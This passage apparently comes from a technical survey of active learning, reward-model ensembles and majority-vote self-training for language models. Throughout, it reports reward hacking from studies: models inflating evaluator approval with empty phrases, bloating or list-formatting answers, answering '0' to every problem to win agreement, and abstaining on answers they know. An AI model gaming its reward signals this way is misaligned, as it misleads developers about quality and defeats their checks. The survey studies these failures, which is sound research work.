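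The methods kept choosing questions that the models could not learn to answer. Some required reading a word in the picture, others needed outside knowledge, such as what a car's emblem is associated with, and others were too vague to have one answer. Karamcheti and colleagues call these collective outliers, because they form groups and no single question looks unusual. When the researchers removed more of these outliers from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy, which is good evidence that the outliers caused much of the failure.

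A model that cannot read text in images may guess differently each time parts of the model are switched off. BALD treats this variation as a lack of knowledge that a label could fix, but another label does not teach the model to read. BALD's scores for such questions can therefore stay high while the labelling budget runs out. Karamcheti and colleagues identified the outliers by tracking how a model's confidence in each answer changed during training on labelled data, so a developer could not use the same check before paying for labels.

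### What the labelled set leaves out

Choosing the most disputed of 16 candidates almost never selects an item from the less disputed half of the pool, because all 16 candidates would have to come from that half. The chance of this is 0.5¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. In a run with 4,096 labels, as in Gleave and Irving's experiment, the expected number of labels from the less disputed half is therefore 0.06, compared with about 2,048 under random choice. This calculation assumes that there are no ties, and it counts each item by the half it is in when chosen, since items can move between the halves as the ensemble changes.

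Whole groups can go unlabelled in this way. Suppose an ensemble moderates 1,000 forum comments, and every member mistakes a harmless expression in one dialect for abuse. The ensemble unanimously but wrongly flags 45 comments, so none goes to a labeller. Labels on other comments might change the members' predictions about the dialect, but the rule doesn't make this likely. The thresholds that never queried the upper end of the interval failed in the same way.

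Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, point out that when no rule in a class fits the data perfectly, many early active learning algorithms might not find the best rule in that class, even with unlimited labels. Random labelling eventually finds it, because every group appears in the sample in proportion to its size.

### Using the data for another model

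Labelled data often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced. Settles warned that such a dataset is "inherently tied" to that model and may be less useful for a different kind. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) tested this on text classification and on labelling the words in a sentence. New models trained on data chosen by active learning often did worse than models trained on a random sample of the same size. For example, *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes that data chosen with a recurrent network could be worse than random data for a convolutional network, which processes text differently.

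Actively chosen data seems to transfer better between newer models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data chosen with one pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, could generally be reused to train another. It also linked successful transfer to how similar the two models' choices of data were. Similarity between models may therefore help transfer, even though Gleave and Irving suspect that it makes disagreement within an ensemble less informative.

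Preference data can go out of date within a single training run. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of what the task required. In Pong, some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play in endlessly repeating volleys. This happened because the player's behaviour changed during training, which would make early labels less useful no matter how a developer chose them.

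### Importance weighting

A developer can label disputed items more often and still get an unbiased picture of the whole pool. Beygelzimer and colleagues give each item a known probability p of being labelled and weight each label by 1/p. For N items, the estimated error rate is

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ (error / p), summed over the labelled items

where error is 1 if the model was wrong on the item and 0 if it was right. An item on which the model was wrong adds 1/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds p × 1/p = 1, the same as if every item had a label.

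In the forum example, suppose the ensemble's members disagree on 100 of the 1,000 comments, and the majority verdict is wrong on 40 of those. The majority verdict is also wrong on the 45 dialect comments, so its true error rate is 8.5%. The developer labels every disputed comment, and labels each agreed comment with a probability of 10%.

| | Comments | Errors | Chance of a label | Expected labels | Expected errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
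|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 100 | 40 | 100% | 100 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Agreed | 900 | 45 | 10% | 90 | 4.5 | 10 | 45 |

Without weights, the estimated error rate is 44.5/190, or 23%, which is too high because disputed comments are over-represented. With weights, the errors add up to 85 out of 1,000, which is the correct 8.5%. Training can use the same weights, so that each labelled dialect comment counts as the roughly ten comments it represents.

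If the developer never labels agreed comments, p is 0 for those comments and the weight 1/p is undefined. They add nothing to the sum, and reweighting the disputed comments cannot correct for this. The estimate is then 40 out of 1,000, or 4%, whether the ensemble is wrong on none of the 900 agreed comments or all of them. Strict cut-offs cause this problem, as in AERO, where a prompt below the cut-off cannot reach the labeller in that round.

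Beygelzimer and colleagues nevertheless prove a guarantee for a rule that can set p, the probability of labeling an item, to zero. The rule sets p to the largest difference between the losses of any two remaining hypotheses on the item. If all of them make the same prediction, p is 0, but that item's label could not help choose between them. With high probability, the rule keeps the best hypothesis in the class. As with the agnostic algorithms, it does not reveal errors that all the remaining hypotheses share. An ensemble of a few trained networks also may not include the best hypothesis.

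Giving every item a minimum chance of being labeled solves the problem of zero probabilities, but a very low minimum makes the estimate unreliable. In the forum example, a minimum of 10% gives the estimated error rate a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Lowering it to 1% cuts the expected number of labels on agreed comments from 90 to 9, but raises the standard deviation to nearly 7 points. The developer would then have a 64% chance of finding none of the 45 dialect errors, in which case the estimate would again be 4%.

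## Do reward-model ensembles stop a model from exploiting errors?

Developers often train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want, so the language model can raise its score by writing better answers or ones that the reward model overrates. If it relies on overrated answers, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should make this harder, because the reward models may not all overrate the same answers.

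There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. Best-of-K selection draws K answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. It usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model drifts from its original behaviour.

### Rules for combining scores

If M reward models give an answer the scores r, with mean r̄, the three main rules are

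average: R = r̄

lowest score: R = min r

variance penalty: R = r̄ − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. The table applies them to three answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Overrated by one model | 4 | 13, 4, 4 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Overrated by all | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

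Averaging the scores does not penalize disagreement, so one model's mistake can rank a bad answer above a sound one. Taking the lowest score rules out answers that any model scores poorly, and the variance penalty rules out answers whose scores are far apart. Neither rule helps with the third answer, because the models share the same error. A shared error leaves the variance unchanged and raises the result of all three rules by its full amount.

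The two conservative rules can also reject good answers. An answer with scores of 10, 7 and 7 has a higher average than one with three scores of 7.5, but loses to it under both rules.

Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models to share a common scale. Preference training determines only the gap between two answers' scores, so one model could add 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt and never give the lowest score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

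### The first experiments

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles for this purpose in language models. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judges, labelling the training comparisons and later grading the results. Each ensemble had five much smaller reward models trained on the same data, which differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

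Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models in best-of-K selection from up to 12,500 answers, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The lowest-score and variance-penalty rules showed no over-optimisation, but averaging led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules prevented over-optimisation with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

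In this design the gold model defines quality. If it overrated long answers, an ensemble that also overrated them would be counted as correct. The experiment therefore shows that ensembles reduce errors in imitating the gold model, but it can't reveal errors about human preferences that the gold model and the ensemble share.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The experiment tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models built on one pretrained model are too alike, but only for scoring answers, not for choosing labels.

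In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the best-of-K summaries chosen by an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. PaLM 2, a second judge that had not seen that data, also rated ensembles above single reward models, but its ratings revealed more reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

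### Errors that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how the language models behaved after reinforcement learning and found several patterns that all the reward models rewarded.

- The chat assistant wrote about half of its answers in a list format. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected answers.
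- The Reddit summaries doubled in length. They also copied more, and the longest sequence of characters that a summary had in common with the post doubled too. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.
- A model trained to keep news summaries consistent with their source wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that leaves out the numbers cannot get one wrong, but it tells the reader less.

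Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from their training data. If every reward model has learned that slightly longer summaries are slightly better, they may all give a very long summary similarly high scores. This is direct evidence that ensembles fail under optimisation, which is stronger than evidence that reward models make the same errors.

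The failure also occurs when the evaluators come from different developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, without using the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

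Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, adding a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model whose weights stayed fixed. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again fell late in training as the reward increased. Averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. A high reward therefore requires high probabilities from nearly all the evaluators, but the model still found worthless solutions that most of them scored highly.

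Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it 1% prevented the collapse with only a slight loss of accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts tested this remedy with the model as its own sole evaluator, so the experiment doesn't show how well the remedy would work with the ensemble.

Errors that judges share can also teach a model to withhold correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about these capitals. On questions outside the training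 set, the trained models then answered "I don't know" for 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could name before training.

The vote didn't help because the judges wrongly rejected many of the same answers. When one of the four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. This overlap didn't show up in overall accuracy or the abstention rate, because a grader that rejected answers at random could produce similar totals.

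### Why optimisation finds shared errors

A shared error can be rare in a model's ordinary answers but common in the answers that selection picks. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes every reward model score that answer above any honest one. A person reading random answers would seldom see the phrase, but best-of-64 selection would return an answer containing it on about 6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on about 63%. Reinforcement learning would make the phrase more likely in later answers, so the search for high-scoring answers would find it more often.

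Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on this effect for errors that average zero before selection. Let z be the error that remains in an answer's score after averaging the judges, and let v measure its spread. For normally distributed errors, v is simply the variance. The overstatement is the amount by which the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality, so it cannot be more than the largest of the K errors. For any positive number t,

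expected largest error ≤ (1/t) · log(sum of the K expected values of exp(tz)) ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The second step assumes that large errors are no more common than a normal distribution with variance v would allow. Choosing the t that makes the right side smallest, √(2 log K / v), gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

With v = 1 and natural logarithms, the bound is 1.67 for K = 4 and 2.88 for K = 64. The expected largest of K independent normal errors is lower, at 1.03 and about 2.34. A randomly chosen answer would have an expected error of zero, so the overstatement comes entirely from selection.

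Averaging cannot reduce v below the variance of the shared error. The table gives the bound for the two four-judge panels compared earlier, where each judge had an error variance of 1.

| Share of each judge's error variance that is common to all | v after averaging | Bound for K = 4 | Bound for K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.95 | 1.64 |
| 90% | 0.925 | 1.60 | 2.77 |

Even in the 10% panel, shared error makes up 31% of the variance that remains after averaging, and it would make up 64% with 16 judges. As a panel grows, a larger share of the errors that selection can still exploit are shared by the judges.

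The bound limits the overstatement but does not imply that quality will fall. If errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, a longer search still finds better answers on average, although the scores exaggerate the improvement. The collapses in the experiments must have another cause, such as errors that grow as answers move away from the training data.

In reinforcement learning, the errors enter through an exponential. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to training with a KL penalty of strength β:

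new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

If an answer is overrated by one point, training multiplies its probability by an extra factor of exp(1/β), compared with an equally good answer that is scored correctly. This factor is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A weak penalty (a small β) can therefore make a rare overrated answer the model's usual one.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also study ensembles whose members are independent draws from one training process, where the developer trains a model on the members' average score. They prove that as the number of members n grows, the model's true quality converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to the quality that would come from training on the average of all the reward models the process could produce. A large enough ensemble therefore solves the problem if that average equals the true reward. But if the process tends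 to produce reward models that overrate lists, a large ensemble's average score will too.

### Do better weights help?

Giving some judges more weight might work better than a plain average. Afrin and Shihab compared several rules using five judges and a small language model that solved about 3% of GSM8K problems per attempt. They used each rule to pick one of 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

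| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to model causes of shared error | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Variance penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of the judges' errors | 13 |

No rule was reliably better than the average, since the leading rules got only one more problem right. The language model rarely produced correct answers, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for one of the rules. The five-judge panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it clearly reduced the overstatement.

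*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) also found little difference between the rules. Four-member ensembles matched human preferences about helpfulness 55.0% of the time with the average, 54.8% with the lowest score and 54.6% with the variance penalty. The paper's own method, which trains several specialised components inside one reward model and then merges them, reached up to 57.6%. During reinforcement learning, this method usually earned higher gold scores than the ensembles, but its scores still declined after their peak.

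### Removing preference pairs before training

Developers can also apply reward models earlier, to clean the human preference data that later models learn from. For each pair of answers, a reward model gives a gap

d = score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer

A negative d means that the reward model disagrees with the human label. With several reward models, a developer can remove

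- the pairs with the lowest average d;
- the pairs for which d is negative in more than half of the models;
- only the pairs for which d is negative in all of them; or
- every pair on which the models disagree with one another.

*MIRA* (2026), a system for generating videos of hands handling objects, uses a variant of the last rule. It has three reward signals and accepts a video as a good or bad example only if at least two signals support that label and none contradicts it.

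A filter that drops the pairs with the highest variance in the gap d could remove clear preferences before meaningless ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same conversations and found that the standard deviation of d was largest where the average gap was strongly positive or strongly negative. In one pair, people preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over an answer that gave one, and the average gap was 9.16 with a standard deviation of 0.99. Another pair contained two nearly identical questions about a running routine, and the average gap was almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.22.

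In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The method that gave the highest average reward on all four removed pairs where a majority of six reward models preferred the response the human had rejected. On one safety dataset, it raised the score from 6.3 to 8.5. This method mainly tests whether the models agree with the human, although Yeh and Li describe it as filtering out pairs with high disagreement among reward models. It keeps a pair when the models split three to three and removes a pair when all six disagree with the human label.

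Removing only the pairs that all six reward models scored against the label gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the four datasets. The majority rule removes those pairs and others, so label quality alone does not easily explain the difference. Another reward model scored these results, and it could share the committee's preferences.

If the reward models share a bias, this kind of filter can make the data worse. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 100 pairs, and people label 70 of them correctly and 30 incorrectly. If all the reward models score the longer answer higher, the majority rule removes the 70 correct labels and keeps the 30 wrong ones, leaving data that looks consistent.

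Few studies have checked the pairs that pass such filters. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that their majority rule kept and found that they tended to have clearer prompts than the rejected pairs. They did not estimate how many of the kept labels were wrong, and they acknowledge that their evaluation cannot measure how many bad pairs a method misses. Wang and colleagues came closer to such an estimate by having GPT-4 label pairs from a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gap, 54.4% of those with a gap near zero and 16.4% of those with the most negative gap. This is good evidence that the filter finds many doubtful labels, but weaker evidence that the labels it accepts are correct, because GPT-4 may share a bias with the reward models.

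Larger projects also concentrate their checks on disagreements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers sent a preference pair to a language model for relabelling only if their best current reward model disagreed with its label. About 5 million pairs passed a consistency check without further labelling. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that three strong language models gave unanimous verdicts on 81.5% of 454 criteria for grading medical answers. It warns that a majority vote is not ground truth, but proposes human review only for criteria where the models disagreed, which would leave about 370 unanimous verdicts unchecked.

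## What happens when a model trains on the answers it agrees on?

Under some widely used training methods, a language model learns nothing from a question if all its sampled answers earn the same reward. Agreement among samples therefore affects training even when developers know the correct answers. Developers who lack correct answers can instead reward the model for giving its own most common answer.

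### Difficulty filtering

Models often train on problems that a program can mark. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has one of −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0.

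The strength of the signal depends on how mixed the rewards are. If a share p of the answers is right, the average squared advantage is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is the variance of the rewards.

| Right answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0 |

Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes groups with mixed rewards contribute more equally, but a group with identical rewards still contributes nothing.

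Developers therefore often remove such questions before training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every problem 16 times and kept the problems it solved between 1 and 15 times. This difficulty filtering drops the problems a model failed every time as well as those it solved every time. Some of the dropped problems are ones the model can sometimes solve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance (0.95¹⁶) of failing all 16 attempts.

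A developer with an answer key can tell which of the dropped problems the model has mastered and which it fails, and could return to the failures later or train the model on written solutions. Without a key, the developer can't distinguish a problem on which all 16 samples give the same wrong answer from one the model has mastered.

CrowdSelect (2026) uses a similar method with many language models to choose synthetic instructions for fine-tuning. Each model responds to every instruction, and a reward model scores the responses. One of CrowdSelect's measures favours instructions whose responses get widely different scores. If all the models make the same mistake and the reward model gives their responses similar scores, the instruction ranks low on that measure.

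### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority-vote reward uses the model's most common answer to a question in place of an answer key. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this as test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. The model answers each question many times, and each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

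Suppose the right answer to a problem is 24, but five of eight samples say 18. The average reward is then 5/8.

| Answer | Samples | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| 24 (right) | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| 30 (wrong) | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The vote makes 18 more likely and penalizes the right answer just as much as the other wrong answer. In the next round, six or seven samples may be 18. Once all eight are, every advantage is 0, and the reward for this question can no longer correct the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle with a "false-popular" answer whose share of the vote grows over successive rounds.

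If five samples had given 24 instead, the vote would have produced the same rewards as the answer key. When each question is considered separately, majority-vote reward therefore strengthens the answer the model already gives most often. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove that this reward drives the model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. They also note that a model could get the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

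*TTRL* nevertheless reported large gains. The trained model could outperform the majority vote that supplied its labels, and it came close to a model trained on the true answers. Reinforcing existing preferences on each question separately cannot explain how the model outperformed the vote, because the labels were no more accurate than the vote.

### Gains followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of how long such gains last. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with majority votes over 32 samples per problem, and trained the same model with true answers for comparison. They repeated this on three training sets and measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

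At its best, the self-trained model scored about twice as high as the original model, whichever training set it used. On two of the sets, it matched a model trained on true answers. DAPO, the largest set, has 17,398 problems and is more difficult. On DAPO, the self-trained model at first kept pace with the model trained on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed, while the other model kept improving. Performance collapsed similarly on one of the easier sets when self-training continued for more than two passes through the data.

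As accuracy fell, the reward the model gave itself jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This strategy maximises the reward because all 32 samples always match. The model had learned to produce agreement directly, instead of making ordinary mistakes that happened to coincide.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar failure in a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the model was giving 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems. It correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but it answered 0 to both questions. Both responses earned the full reward. The model's reasoning still contained the correct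 results, so it had not simply lost the ability to solve the problems.

Training on agreement failed in both studies. The collapse resembles the one Rentschler and Roberts saw when a model optimised for its evaluators' approval, except that here the vote is the only evaluator.

#### Agreement without accuracy

A developer who watched only agreement would see steady progress. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and tracked the majority ratio, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The ratio rose much faster when training used majority votes than when it used true answers. It soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off around step 125.

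Training on majority-vote answers raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on true answers raised it to 62.7%. The 62.7% is an upper bound, because that model was trained on the answers to the problems it was tested on. In the majority-vote run, the share of sampled answers that matched the majority reached its maximum while most answers were still wrong. Yang and colleagues tried to improve the labels by using the model's confidence, and they gave less weight to questions with very few distinct answers. Their best version reached only 23.5% accuracy.

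*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same problem in the labels. When three Qwen models were trained on mathematics problems with majority-vote reward, the accuracy of the vote dropped sharply. It stayed stable with a method that also used rephrased versions of the questions. Rephrasing adds variation that repeated sampling lacks, but Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found with finance questions that a model can repeat an error when the wording changes.

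When Shafayat and colleagues trained on a small set of questions, the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off but did not collapse. They suggest that the model quickly settles on one answer to each problem, after which every advantage is zero and learning stops. A large training set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, so training continues to reward a strategy that produces agreement on every problem.

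### Which answer wins

Training on a small set can therefore make a model settle on one answer to each question, and which answer it settles on depends partly on chance. Suppose a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and a single wrong answer 55% of the time. In a vote of eight samples with ties broken at random, the right answer wins about 39% of the time. If it wins the first few votes, training can make it more common than the wrong answer, and it can then remain so.

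Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated the odds before training. They had three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters answer ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter. They counted a question as locked in once one letter reached a probability of 95%. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer later overtook the locked-in answer on any of them.

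If two answers start close together and well ahead of the rest, the chance that the runner-up wins is approximately

P(Z > (g + b) / s)

where Z is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the leaders (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), s is the amount of noise that the votes add, and b is a correction for spillover. The noise grows with the square root of the learning step, so smaller steps make the outcome less random. Spillover occurs because all the answers depend on the same weights. When training makes an unpopular answer less likely, it also shifts the two leaders, often by different amounts.

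For example, probabilities of 42% and 38% give a gap g of 0.1. If s is 0.2 and there is no spillover, the runner-up wins 31% of the time. This rises to 60% if spillover works against the leader with b = −0.15. Without spillover, the formula fitted the actual training runs only when Hwang and colleagues multiplied the learning step by 12 to 40.

They also simulated each run using measurements of the untrained model. In most settings, these forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes by 0.057 to 0.084 in Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the actual outcome. This is strong evidence that the model's state before training largely determines the odds. The experiments used single-letter answers, so they do not show whether the same formula works for long written solutions.

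Lock-in can correct errors or entrench them. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the second-place answer was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their forecasts to find questions whose outcome is still open and labeling those. This would reduce labeling, but the skipped questions would include those on which the model strongly prefers a wrong answer.

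*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reliability of the vote to indicate how much a label depends on which samples were drawn. This can identify narrow votes that different samples might have reversed. But a self-consistent error produces the same wrong label every time, so it counts as perfectly reliable by this measure.

### Models that write their own questions

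Self-play systems remove the need for a supply of questions as well as answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each of them ten times. If a share p̂ of the Solver's answers matches the most common one, the Challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2 |p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions. A question that splits the Solver five to five earns 1, a majority of seven out of ten earns 0.6, and a unanimous answer earns nothing. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one, and the Solver trains with the majority answer as the label. The two steps repeat.

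R-Zero thus uses disagreement to choose the questions and agreement to label them. In active learning, a person would label the disputed items, but R-Zero takes the label from the same samples that disagree, and their vote is least reliable on the questions that the Challenger learns to write. p̂ measures agreement, so it can differ from the Solver's success rate. If five answers share one mistake and only two are right, the question earns the maximum reward and its label is wrong. R-Zero drops questions with unanimous answers, so it neither trains on self-consistent errors nor corrects them.

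Three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points. VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of the labels, checked against answers from a strong language model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% to 63% over the same rounds. The Solver therefore improved while more than a third of its latest labels were wrong. With further rounds, performance eventually fell in every model Huang and colleagues tested. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

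The Challenger was learning to write harder questions, so the drop in label accuracy does not by itself show that the Solver was getting worse. *Autonomous Evolutionary Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports an even larger decline in a self-play system that is also called AERO but is unrelated to Singhal and colleagues' method. Majority votes by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were right on only 35% of questions in the fifth round, and the paper attributes the fall to harder questions. The system's own labelling method also became less accurate, but remained much more accurate than the vote.

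Some of R-Zero's added difficulty was not useful. A long, confusing question can split the Solver's answers just as well as a good one. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran the system and measured the variety of word pairs in its questions. This fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, and rose again only as the questions became extremely long. Yu and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder mainly because they were longer, without requiring deeper reasoning.

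### How training can survive wrong labels

A model can improve even when many of its training labels are wrong, because each update combines hundreds of questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question itself, and the rest comes from the other questions in the batch. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many other wrong labels change the model in the same direction.

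In a batch of B questions, let ε be the share with a wrong label. Let ρ_g be the average similarity in direction between the weight changes that the true labels would produce on different questions, and let ρ_e be the same similarity for the errors that wrong labels introduce. If a typical error is as large as a typical correct contribution, the size m of the misdirected part of the update, relative to the correct update, is

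m² = ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

When 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g = 0.02, the update deviates from the correct direction by the following angles, assuming the errors do not also shorten the update.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as similar as the correct contributions (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 13° | 19° |
| 10,000 | 2° | 17° |

Unrelated errors cancel as the batch grows, but errors with a common direction leave a deviation of about 17° however large the batch is. Similarly, adding judges to a panel cannot remove an error they all share.

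Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of training updates in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. On average, the update from majority votes pointed the same way as the update from true answers, within the margin of error, and the errors were about as unrelated as those from a random reward. The researchers then corrupted the true labels in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by response length, so that the longest correct answers counted as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, reduced it to 0.29. When they flipped 31% by length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

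The effect was large enough to reverse the outcome in the eight-sample example. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet to a first approximation the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The model also improved on problems outside its training set. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems, and after 20 steps it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain.

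Rahman and colleagues provide independent support. They replaced the correct answers to some of the training problems with each model's most common wrong answer, which is the label a wrong majority vote would give. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse in these subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

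Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on majority votes. In Wilson and colleagues' main experiment, 20 steps of training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single samples by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for true answers. The gap was larger for the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority-vote training mostly taught the model to give its most common answer more consistently, and it corrected far fewer of the errors that remain after a vote.

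#### Why the studies reach different results

Wilson and colleagues analysed 20 steps of training and nothing later, while the collapses came after hundreds of steps. Even within those 20 steps, errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A model that begins to answer 0 to everything makes the same kind of error on every question, so larger batches would not cancel it. The cancellation result therefore explains the early gains and is compatible with the later collapse.

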